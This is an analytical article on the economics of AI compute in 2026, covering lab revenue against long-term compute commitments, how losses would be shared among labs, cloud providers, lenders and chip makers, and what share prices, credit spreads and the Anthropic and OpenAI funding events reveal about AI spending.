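Falling token prices can increase the computing that customers use while lowering the revenue earned per unit of computing. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs software developers 40% as much as Claude Fable 5.1 and has similar abilities in most tasks. Customers who switch have to use 2.5 times as many tokens for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same. If the cheaper model also needs 60% less computing per token, Anthropic's compute bill stays the same too. If it needs only 30% less, Anthropic needs 75% more compute for the same revenue, and its revenue per compute dollar falls from $2.08 to $1.19, which a forecast of token use alone would not show.

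A strong rival can take demand from a lab much faster than the lab can adjust its orders. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 19 days later. In its fourth week, Opus 5.5 took 33.4% of estimated spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had 5.9% in early December, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at a similar point after its launch. Google also launched Gemini 4 Argon in October at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. OpenRouter's customers switch more easily than most, but compute contracts that run for five years or more leave a lab exposed to many such releases.

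Restrictions on AI development could also leave a lab with capacity it can't use as planned. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September to do safety research, and said on 30 November that the pause had hurt it competitively. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic have since published data on their models' training as a possible basis for common limits on the pace of development. Neither step is legally binding, but a binding limit on training would affect a large part of a lab's compute, since research and training took about half of OpenAI's in 2025. Such a limit could lengthen or shorten the payback period. The lab would need fewer chips for research, but each model would probably keep its customers longer because rivals would release better ones more slowly.

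Governments already restrict who can use AI chips and where companies can build data centres. US export controls restrict Chinese companies' use of the chips, and Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a Stargate site, has banned future data centres. A local ban reduces supply, which helps owners that already have a site and power, but a company that planned to expand there must queue for power elsewhere.

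## Tracing who bears the loss if demand falls short

When a lab orders too much capacity, its contracts determine how much of the loss it bears and how much its suppliers bear. Suppose a gigawatt of computing costs $38 billion to build. A lab rents it for about $12 billion a year, at $3 per GPU-hour, and sells about $25 billion of services, at the ratio of revenue to compute that Anthropic reached in its best quarter. Then the lab's customers stop buying. The table shows what each company still owes, assuming the site's owner borrowed 80% of the cost at 9% interest and repays the loan in equal yearly amounts over five years.

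| Company | Money at stake | Who may stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's customers | $25 billion a year | Most may, with little or no notice |
| Lab | $12 billion a year in rent | Nobody under a take-or-pay contract. Under terms like SpaceXAI's, the lab may leave on 90 days' notice |
| Cloud company or neocloud | $7.8 billion a year to its lender, plus $0.9 billion of running costs | It can save some electricity but must repay the loan |
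| Project company, if one owns the site | The rent it receives | It has no other income, so it stops when its tenant does |
| Lender | $30.4 billion already lent | It can claim the chips, the rental contract and any guarantee |
| Chip maker | Already paid for its chips | It owes nothing unless it guaranteed the rent or the loan |

Each company absorbs the loss until it can leave its contract or runs out of money.

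### What Anthropic owes and what its customers owe

About $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, according to Kahn. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, or 12 weeks of revenue at the second quarter's pace. By the end of September, commitments had grown to $13.8 billion, but sales had grown faster, so this was less than 11 weeks of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

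Anthropic's own payments are much less flexible. Sean calculates that the minimum payments it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year. That is half of its annualized third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic must also pay for leased chips, buildings and power. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

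Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering business customers lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. Anthropic gives up some margin, and customers who accept take on some of the risk, because they may pay for AI they don't use.

At the end of September it also had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion of undrawn credit, together about twice what it owed for compute and infrastructure over the following 12 months.

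By a rough estimate, Anthropic would run out of cash within about 21 months if its revenue fell to half its third-quarter rate, or about $34 billion a year, and stayed there. According to its 2 November filing, it owes $69.8 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first year. Its other costs, excluding stock-based pay, ran at about $18 billion a year in the third quarter. It would therefore use about $54 billion of cash in the first year, leaving $78 billion. Its commitments then average at least $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, so the remaining cash would last no more than about nine months.

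If Anthropic could drop every cancellable or conditional commitment, its cash would last longer, up to about three years. Both estimates exclude its undrawn credit, the proceeds of its share sale and any spending cuts. A halving would be a severe reversal for a company whose revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. In this test, Anthropic could absorb one bad year but would struggle with two or three.

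Global Data Center Hub points out that Anthropic's 20-year power agreements run four times as long as its chip leases. If demand were weak when the chip leases ended, Anthropic would have to lease new chips to use the power or pay for power it didn't need.

Under the SpaceXAI contracts, the supplier would take the loss much sooner. Anthropic can leave both contracts by about the end of June 2027, and Zinner notes that the prospectus doesn't disclose what costs SpaceXAI would still have to cover. SpaceXAI would keep the chips and need a new tenant, probably when other owners were looking for tenants too.

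### Cloud companies that depend on a few labs

The reliability of a cloud company's backlog depends on the customers who signed the contracts. AIStockWire attributes 89% of $1.57 trillion in contracts to OpenAI and Anthropic. The table compares the labs' share at four suppliers.

| Supplier | Backlog | Labs' contracts | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $523 billion (November 2025) | OpenAI, about $300 billion | Up to 57% |
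| Microsoft | $625 billion (December 2025) | OpenAI, about $280 billion | 45% |
| CoreWeave | $66.8 billion (December 2025) | OpenAI, up to $22.4 billion | Up to 34% |
| AWS | $578 billion (September 2026) | OpenAI and Anthropic, about $248 billion | 43% |

Microsoft itself reported its 45% share in January 2026. The other percentages are contract value divided by backlog, so they are too high if the supplier has already delivered part of the service or left part of the contract out of its backlog.

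Companies with similar percentages face different risks. Microsoft had more demand than it could supply in October 2026, so it could probably move much of OpenAI's capacity to other customers. Oracle has a profitable software business but is borrowing heavily to build data centres. In February 2026 it planned to raise $45–50 billion during the year, about half of it from shares and similar securities. CoreWeave has little income apart from renting out computing, and Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024.

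If a lab stopped paying rent on a data centre, the owner would lose the difference between the old rent and whatever a new tenant paid. If a new tenant took a one-gigawatt site at a 40% discount, the owner would lose $4.8 billion of its $12 billion yearly rent, and more if the site stood empty first.

The discount would probably be larger if the departing tenant were large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If it gave up a large part of that, its suppliers would all be looking for new tenants at once, and rents would fall even for owners who had never dealt with OpenAI.

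### Cash, bonds and shares

The largest cloud companies have paid for most of their data centres with cash from their other businesses, so no lender can demand that money back. If the data centres earn too little, shareholders bear the loss, because the money could have gone to dividends or other investments.

*Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026) reported Microsoft's first US investment-grade bond sale in more than nine years. Microsoft announced the pricing of $25 billion of notes on 30 October. It planned to divide the sale into ten parts, repayable after two to 40 years, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA in *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026).

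The notes are unsecured, so noteholders have no claim on particular chips. They rely on Microsoft's income as a whole, which makes sense for a 40-year loan to a company whose servers last six years at most. Microsoft has the highest credit rating. If it paid 6% on all $25 billion, interest would be $1.5 billion a year, compared with free cash flow of $18.6 billion in the third quarter alone. Shareholders would therefore bear the loss from a failed data centre long before bondholders did.

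Meta chose to sell shares. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*, reported that about $60 billion would come from new non-voting shares. Meta also launched a $22.5 billion sale of ordinary shares and offered 250 million units of preferred stock that later converts into ordinary shares. The preferred stock accounts for the remaining $12.5 billion if each unit cost $50. The $95 billion equals about two-thirds of Meta's expected capex for 2026.

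Meta then raised the ordinary share sale to $25 billion, or 40 million shares at $625 each. The sale uses forward agreements with two banks, so Meta will receive the money only when those agreements settle, which must happen by 19 November 2027. It expects about $24.9 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026).

Meta doesn't have to repay the money it raises by selling shares if its AI spending fails. The new shareholders would share the loss with the existing ones. Selling shares makes a default less likely, but existing shareholders give up part of the profit if the spending succeeds.

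The largest US technology companies have borrowed $387 billion through bonds since the start of 2025, InternetUA reports. Data-centre developers and the big cloud companies raised more than $313 billion in 2026, almost three times as much as in all of 2025. The two groups overlap, so the totals can't be added together.

### A chip loan when the rent halves

A neocloud usually can't borrow on the strength of its other businesses, so its lenders take a claim on the chips and on the rent that customers have promised to pay. A loan to buy the $100 rack from the earlier examples shows how much protection this gives.

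The rack rents for $45 a year and costs $10 a year to run. The neocloud pays $20 of the price itself and borrows $80 at 9% for five years. The yearly payment is:

80 × 0.09 ÷ (1 − 1.09⁻⁵) ≈ $20.60

In the first year the rack brings in $35 after running costs, 1.7 times the payment. The table compares three outcomes.

| Year | Loan payment | Cash if rent stays at $45 | Cash if rent halves after year 2 | Cash if rent falls 20% a year | Still owed at year end |
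|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.6 | $35.0 | $35.0 | $35.0 | $66.6 |
| 2 | $20.6 | $35.0 | $35.0 | $26.0 | $52.1 |
| 3 | $20.6 | $35.0 | **$12.5** | **$18.8** | $36.2 |
| 4 | $20.6 | $35.0 | **$12.5** | **$13.0** | $18.9 |
| 5 | $20.6 | $35.0 | **$12.5** | **$8.4** | 0 |

Income stops covering the payment in year 3 in both bad cases (shown in bold). The rent can fall by 32%, to about $30.60, before that happens. According to reports in November 2026, some multi-year rents had fallen by 30–40%, so a neocloud that had to sign a new tenant at those prices would be close to that limit or past it.

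The neocloud can avoid default in year 3 if it has kept its early surplus. If the rent halves after year 2, it has by then collected $28.90 more than its loan payments, and the shortfalls over the next three years total $24.20. It would repay the loan and finish with about $4.70 in return for the $20 it put in. But a fast-growing neocloud has probably spent its early surplus on more racks.

If it has, the lender takes over a rack that earns $12.50 a year, with $52.10 of the loan still outstanding. Three more years of that income, discounted at 9%, are worth about $31.60, so the lender loses about $20, or 39% of that balance. To be repaid in full even if the rent halved on the first day, a lender could advance only about $49.

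A fixed five-year contract removes this risk as long as the tenant keeps paying. Lenders therefore need to check the tenant's finances and its right to end the contract, as well as the price of chips.

### Tighter lending in November

Lenders were already sceptical about the value of Nvidia's chips before rents fell. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reported on 1 October that Nvidia had a very large financing plan, and that banks and investors valued its chips and the infrastructure around them less highly than Nvidia did. Nvidia benefits from a high valuation because customers who can borrow more against its chips can buy more of them.

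*Banks are getting nervous about lending to data center operators* (Mark, 2026) reports that after the fall in technology shares, lenders looked harder at cash flow, construction deadlines and whether customers could leave their contracts. *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (The Culled Criterion, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report, says that banks tightened terms even for projects whose repayment a hyperscaler had guaranteed. Lenders charged more and applied tougher cash-flow tests, and some neoclouds shelved bond sales.

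These accounts are better evidence of tougher tests than of a general cut in the share of chip cost that lenders will finance. But a tougher test can reduce that share in practice. Suppose a lender requires the rack's yearly cash to be at least 1.3 times the loan payment. At a rent of $45, the test would allow a loan larger than $80, so it doesn't reduce the $80 loan. If the lender assumes that rent is 30% lower, cash falls to $21.50, the largest allowable payment is about $16.50, and the loan shrinks to $64. The neocloud now has to put in $36 of its own money instead of $20, although the lender hasn't changed its stated limit on the share it will finance.

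Raising the required ratio to 1.5 as well would reduce the loan to about $56. Smaller loans make lenders safer but slow a neocloud's growth, because it can buy fewer racks with the same amount of its own money.

### Project companies and residual value guarantees

Companies often put a data centre or a batch of chips into a separate project company, which borrows the money, owns the asset and rents it to a tenant. If the rent stops, the lenders can usually claim only the project company's assets, unless another company has given a guarantee. This protects the project's sponsors, so lenders often ask them or the tenant for a promise.

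A common promise is a residual value guarantee, which sets a minimum value for the asset when the lease ends. Suppose the rent on a $100 rack repays all but $25 of the project company's loan, and the company plans to repay the last $25 by selling the rack. If the rack sells for only $5, the guarantor pays the missing $20. Without a guarantee, the lender would lose that $20.

Meta gave such a guarantee for its Hyperion site in Louisiana. According to its October 2025 announcement, the leases start with a four-year term that Meta can extend. For the first 16 years of operation, Meta may have to make a payment, up to a cap, if it leaves and the site is worth too little. Counting only four years of rent would therefore understate what Meta could lose. Investors in the project still bear any loss above the cap.

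Chip makers also give guarantees. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a plan involving about $36 billion of debt, in which a project company would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom would support the chips' residual value. The resulting vehicle, AI XPV Platform, has $34.5 billion of committed debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips were worth nothing, Broadcom would cover 84% of the lenders' loss.

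Nvidia has accepted a similar risk for unsold capacity. Until April 2032, it has to buy CoreWeave capacity that other customers don't take, under an agreement that CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025. The agreement protects CoreWeave and its lenders, but its initial value of $6.3 billion is small next to CoreWeave's $66.8 billion backlog.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Google and Amazon both sell computing to Anthropic and invest in it. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares under a March 2026 agreement and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Amazon bought about $5 billion and promised up to $15 billion more. It also holds the $6.2 billion of older loans.

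Funding from Google and Amazon may be hardest to get when Anthropic needs it most. Google can defer the part of its funding that depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and a fall in demand would make the revenue targets harder to meet. Amazon releases its money in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, so Anthropic might not qualify if it slowed its expansion. Anthropic says it has exceeded Google's revenue targets in the past, and at the end of June it had drawn none of Google's additional money.

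Broadcom's financing is a loan specifically for rent, made through notes worth up to $42 billion. The notes charge 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

Such a loan would let Anthropic keep paying rent through a temporary fall in demand, and the project company's lenders would be paid on time. If demand never recovered, Broadcom would bear much of the loss. Its exposure would be smaller than the $71 billion total of its guarantee and loans, because rent that Anthropic pays with Broadcom's money also reduces the debt that Broadcom guarantees.

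Suppliers that own shares in a struggling lab have a reason to rescue it. Amazon, for example, might accept lower payments to protect its stake and its future rent. The lab would survive, but Amazon's data centres would earn less than contracted, so Amazon's shareholders would bear the loss even though no one had defaulted.

### Regulators' warnings and the reply

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in January 2026 that AI companies were relying less on their own cash and more on debt. Their bulletin *Financing the AI boom* estimated that private credit (loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders) to AI-related companies had passed $200 billion. Those borrowers paid about the same interest margins as other companies, while share prices implied very high future profits. The economists concluded that lenders might be underestimating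 the risk and shareholders overestimating the income.

In the same month, the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter financial conditions, would reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points. The Bank of England had warned in December 2025 that about half of the more than $5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending expected over five years would need outside finance, mostly debt. Both warnings came before most of the borrowing in 2026.

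Defenders of the spending reply that the companies doing most of it have strong balance sheets, which is a good answer to fears that Microsoft or Alphabet will default. If Microsoft wrote off an entire one-gigawatt data centre costing $38 billion, the loss would equal about two quarters of its free cash flow at the third quarter's rate. Amazon's free cash flow is negative, but its operations generated $168.3 billion in cash in the twelve months to September, and it could spend less on new sites.

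The reply is much weaker for neoclouds and project companies, which depend on a few tenants and have little other income. The reply also assumes that the largest companies can cut spending quickly. Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments, and Amazon has about $165 billion of leases that haven't started. If demand fell, they would have to keep paying for much of that capacity while their largest customers asked for lower rent.

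## Interpreting share prices, credit prices and funding rounds

Shareholders and lenders who expect losses can sell, which lowers the price of a company's shares and bonds. Prices therefore give some information about how investors judge AI spending, but not about their reasons. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value on 29 October 2026, the day after it reported its third-quarter results. *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) linked the fall to doubts about AI spending, while *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (Marketplace, 2026) attributed it to weak advertising sales.

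### Share prices after the October results

A share price already reflects what investors expect, so it should move only when the news differs from their expectations. The table compares each company's price change on the next trading day with that of the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies. The company news comes from 鲍, Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps After Earnings* and *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Alphabet's Rare Double Miss*, and Associated Press' *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026).

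| Company and trading day | Spending news | Share price | Nasdaq | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 22 October | Raised the bottom of its 2026 range by $5 billion | About −7% | −2.6% | Revenue above forecasts, profit per share below them, negative free cash flow, a large legal penalty, plans for non-voting shares |
| Microsoft, 29 October | Cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because of late deliveries | −0.2% | −1.4% | Revenue and profit above forecasts |
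| Alphabet, 29 October | Forecast unchanged | −12.6% | −1.4% | Revenue and profit below forecasts, slower growth in search advertising, an $8.7 billion loss on investments |
| Amazon, 30 October | Forecast unchanged, but quarterly spending over 30% above expectations | −1.4% | −2.9% | Profit below forecasts, weak online retail sales |

Amazon had the biggest spending surprise of the four, yet its shares fell by less than the index. Alphabet's forecast didn't change, but its shares had their worst day ever. Four companies are too few to establish a rule, but these results don't fit the idea that investors simply punished spending.

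Alphabet's $500 billion fall also looks too large to be a reaction to this year's capex. Even if investors had decided that the roughly $200 billion planned for 2026 was worthless, that would explain less than half of the fall. For capex to explain the rest, they would also have had to write off spending planned for later years.

Slower growth in search advertising is a better explanation. Revenue there grew 12%, down from 17% the previous quarter, and an analyst quoted by Kiplinger thought this outweighed everything else in the results. Alphabet's management mainly blamed exchange rates, and added that searches answered by AI bring in less money so far.

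The profit miss is weaker evidence. Alphabet earned $2.67 a share, 33 cents less than analysts expected. It has roughly 12 billion shares, so the $8.7 billion investment loss cost it about 70 cents a share before tax. Without that loss, Alphabet would have beaten analysts' forecasts, unless they had already allowed for it. Spending may still have contributed to the fall, since free cash flow was negative and long-term debt had risen from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year.

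Meta's results are harder to untangle because so much happened at once. 鲍 reports that its profit beat expectations, while Kiplinger says its earnings of $3.83 a share fell short, possibly because the two treat the legal penalty differently. Meta's shares rose more than 6% in after-hours trading, then fell 7% the next day. Microsoft's after-hours gain of 6% also disappeared, while Amazon recovered most of an after-hours fall of 7%. Investors evidently hadn't decided how to interpret the results when they first traded on them.

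The shares of Meta's suppliers also fell, although Meta's plan to spend more should benefit them. On 22 October an index of chip companies lost nearly 6%, and CoreWeave and GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, each lost more than 10%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026). One possible reason is that investors doubted whether Meta and others could keep financing such large orders. Another is that a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment had warned of delayed shipments. Tesla cut its own 2026 capex forecast from $25 billion to $20 billion, but its shares still fell 3%.

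Companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value on 30 October. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributed the loss partly to AI spending. The four companies' combined spending forecast was slightly lower than in July, so higher forecasts can't have caused the fall, though the cash they had used might have. Intel fell 28.6% that day after a weak forecast that it blamed on the personal-computer market and manufacturing problems. After these losses, the S&P 500 was only 3.1% below its record.

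*Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) quotes analysts who also disagreed about the cause. Christopher Low of FHN Financial said investors were treating each company's problems as a sign that the whole sector would slow. Dan Ives said the spending was broadly in line with expectations, and that the results had instead exposed uncertainty about which businesses AI would disrupt. Ives expects AI revenue to begin to justify the spending in 2027, a forecast that bears more directly on payback than any of the week's share prices.

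### What credit prices measure

Lenders receive a fixed return, so they care about whether a borrower can pay and much less about how profitable its data centres are. A bond's spread is the extra yield it pays over a government bond of similar length. A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt, with the buyer paying a yearly fee and the seller covering the loss if the company defaults. Either one gives a rough probability:

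Yearly chance of default ≈ yearly fee or spread ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

If insurance against default costs 1.2% a year and lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the implied chance of default is about 2% a year. The true chance is normally lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk.

The cost of five-year insurance on Meta's debt reached a record high in October, according to 鲍. Meta sold its first bonds only in 2022, so the record is short. Banks that have lent to data centres leased to Meta may buy this insurance to limit their exposure, which raises its price even if nobody thinks Meta is more likely to default.

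Microsoft's $25 billion bond sale attracted orders for 4.6 times that amount, while technology companies with lower credit ratings paid clearly more to borrow. In January, economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that AI-related borrowers were paying about the same margins as other companies. Lenders seem to have become choosier during the year. Demand for Microsoft's bonds is weak evidence about AI, because the company's other businesses could repay them.

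Credit prices are more informative for companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which borrow heavily and depend on a few labs. Their share prices also give some information about credit risk, because shareholders bear losses before lenders do. If a neocloud has borrowed 80% of the value of its chips and contracts, a 2% fall in that value reduces the shareholders' stake by 10%. At that level of debt, the fall in CoreWeave's share price on 22 October would reflect only a small change in what investors thought its assets were worth.

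Anthropic's notes to Broadcom pay 9%, about four percentage points more than ten-year US government bonds did in late October. Assuming the same 60% loss on default, that gap implies a nearly 7% chance of default each year. But Broadcom profits from Anthropic's orders and guarantees some of the related debt, so the rate is one term of a larger deal, not a market estimate of Anthropic's risk.

### Anthropic's share offering

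Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70–78 range it had set eight days earlier, and raised the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts the resulting valuation at $1.5 trillion. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

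Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a lower value at $97 than Oreskovic does at $83. The two figures almost certainly use different share counts:

$1.5 trillion ÷ $83 ≈ 18.1 billion shares

$1.3 trillion ÷ $97.17 ≈ 13.4 billion shares

The larger count is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company would have to issue if, for example, employees used their stock options. The smaller one probably covers only shares that already exist. The same difference explains why EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026) gives a lower valuation than others, who valued the same range at up to $1.4 trillion. On the fully diluted count, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

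Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and in the autumn it reportedly hoped for about $2 trillion (Technopolis News, *Anthropic reportedly prices IPO at $83 a share, above its range*, 2026). Much of the later movement in its valuation came from the wider market. Anthropic set its IPO range during a sell-off in AI shares (Nolan, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, 2026).

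The first-day price also comes from trading in only 980 million shares, about 5% of the fully diluted total. A price that a few eager buyers set may not hold if the other owners want to sell.

### OpenAI's smaller funding round

OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By early December, according to a Financial Times report that Ehsan describes, it had secured $11 billion and cut the target to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money. It also gave investors more time to join. Some existing backers questioned the valuation, the way OpenAI presented its annualised figures, and spending commitments that weren't binding.

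A private company negotiates its share price with a small group of investors, so weak demand often appears first as a smaller or slower funding round. OpenAI's valuation fell by about 11%, but the amount it hoped to raise fell by a third. The $1.25 trillion valuation is based on the price some investors agreed to pay for less than 2% of the company. Some of them warn that its public listing, now expected in the first half of 2027, could value it at less.

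OpenAI was also asking for a higher price relative to its revenue. Its $1.25 trillion was about 31 times annualised third-quarter revenue, while Anthropic's $1.5 trillion was about 22 times. Anthropic was growing much faster, so buyers had reason to pay more per dollar of its revenue.

The two deals took place within weeks of each other, and investors wanted more Anthropic shares and fewer OpenAI shares than planned. This difference in demand is better evidence of which lab investors expect to win customers than of whether data centres will pay back their cost. A cloud company that rents chips to both labs could earn the same whichever lab wins them.

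### The profit that a $1.5 trillion valuation requires

It is possible to work backwards from a valuation to the profit that would justify it. Suppose Anthropic pays its shareholders nothing for five years while it invests in growth. From the sixth year it pays out all its profit, which then grows 3% a year. A stream of payments that grows at a rate *g* forever is worth its first payment divided by (*r* − *g*) one year before that payment arrives, where *r* is the yearly return investors require. Discounting that value over five more years gives:

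Value today = profit in year 6 ÷ (*r* − *g*) ÷ (1 + *r*)⁵

Ten-year US government bonds yielded 4.94% on 29 October, according to Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Adding about five percentage points for the risk of owning shares gives a required return of 10%:

Profit in year 6 = $1.5 trillion × 1.10⁵ × (0.10 − 0.03) ≈ $169 billion

Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in its latest fiscal year. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. To justify the valuation, Anthropic would therefore need a yearly profit about two and a half times its current annualized revenue.

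The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. It converts profit to revenue using an assumed after-tax profit margin of 25% for Anthropic.

| Assumption | Yearly profit when payouts begin | Revenue needed | Multiple of third-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $169 billion | $676 billion | 10 |
| Required return of 8% | $110 billion | $441 billion | 6.5 |
| Required return of 12% | $238 billion | $952 billion | 14 |
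| Profit grows 5% a year after year 6 | $121 billion | $483 billion | 7 |
| Payouts begin after ten years | $272 billion | $1,089 billion | 16 |
| First-day closing price ($1.76 trillion) | $198 billion | $792 billion | 12 |

Revenue of $676 billion would be about 11% of the $6 trillion that Bain thinks the whole industry will need by 2031. Anthropic would have to grow by about 49% a year for nearly six years to reach $676 billion. That is far slower than its growth in 2026, when revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone, but few companies have sustained that rate at this size. The 25% margin is well above anything Anthropic has achieved so far. At Microsoft's latest margin of about 40%, Anthropic would need about $425 billion of revenue.

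The same method gives OpenAI a required profit of about $141 billion a year, or three and a half times its third-quarter revenue pace.

### Why a price doesn't give a payback period

The same share price is consistent with very different payback periods, depending on the return investors require. In the first row of the table, an investor who bought at $83 would recover the money in about 13 years, after five years without payouts and eight years of growing ones. If investors require a return of only 8%, the same price implies lower profits and a payback period of nearly 17 years. At 12%, it implies about 11 years.

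The payback period of Anthropic's own spending is different from all of these. It would be about a year and a half at the first half's rate of free cash flow. Shareholders who bought in November have to wait much longer than the company because they paid for the growth that investors expect.

Interest rates also move prices without any news about AI. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell from above 5.30% earlier in October to 4.94%. If the required return fell by the same amount, the value of the $169 billion of profit would have risen from about $1.40 trillion to $1.50 trillion. That 7% rise is as large as Meta's fall after its results, but it would not change the simple payback period of a data centre.

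Competition can move a share price in the opposite direction to AI demand. If people ask chatbots questions they used to type into Google, labs need more computing and data-centre owners earn more, but Alphabet's search business suffers. Part of the fall in Alphabet's share price on 29 October may therefore reflect the success of AI products.

Suppliers' investments also make share prices harder to interpret. Seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares at the offer price, and Parekh describes the group as the AI chip supply chain. Suppose a chip maker buys $100 of a lab's shares and the lab spends the $100 on chips that cost $40 to make. If the lab couldn't have bought those chips otherwise, the chip maker needs the shares to end up worth only $40 to break even, while an outside investor needs them to be worth $100.

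Anthropic's partners paid the same price as outside investors, which limits the distortion. But the partners' $26 billion was about a quarter of the combined total from them and the basic offering, and without it Anthropic might have had to sell more shares to outsiders at a lower price. OpenAI's investors have similar ties. SoftBank and MGX, which share the cost of its Stargate data centres, are expected to join its funding round, and a lower valuation would reduce the value of the shares they already own.
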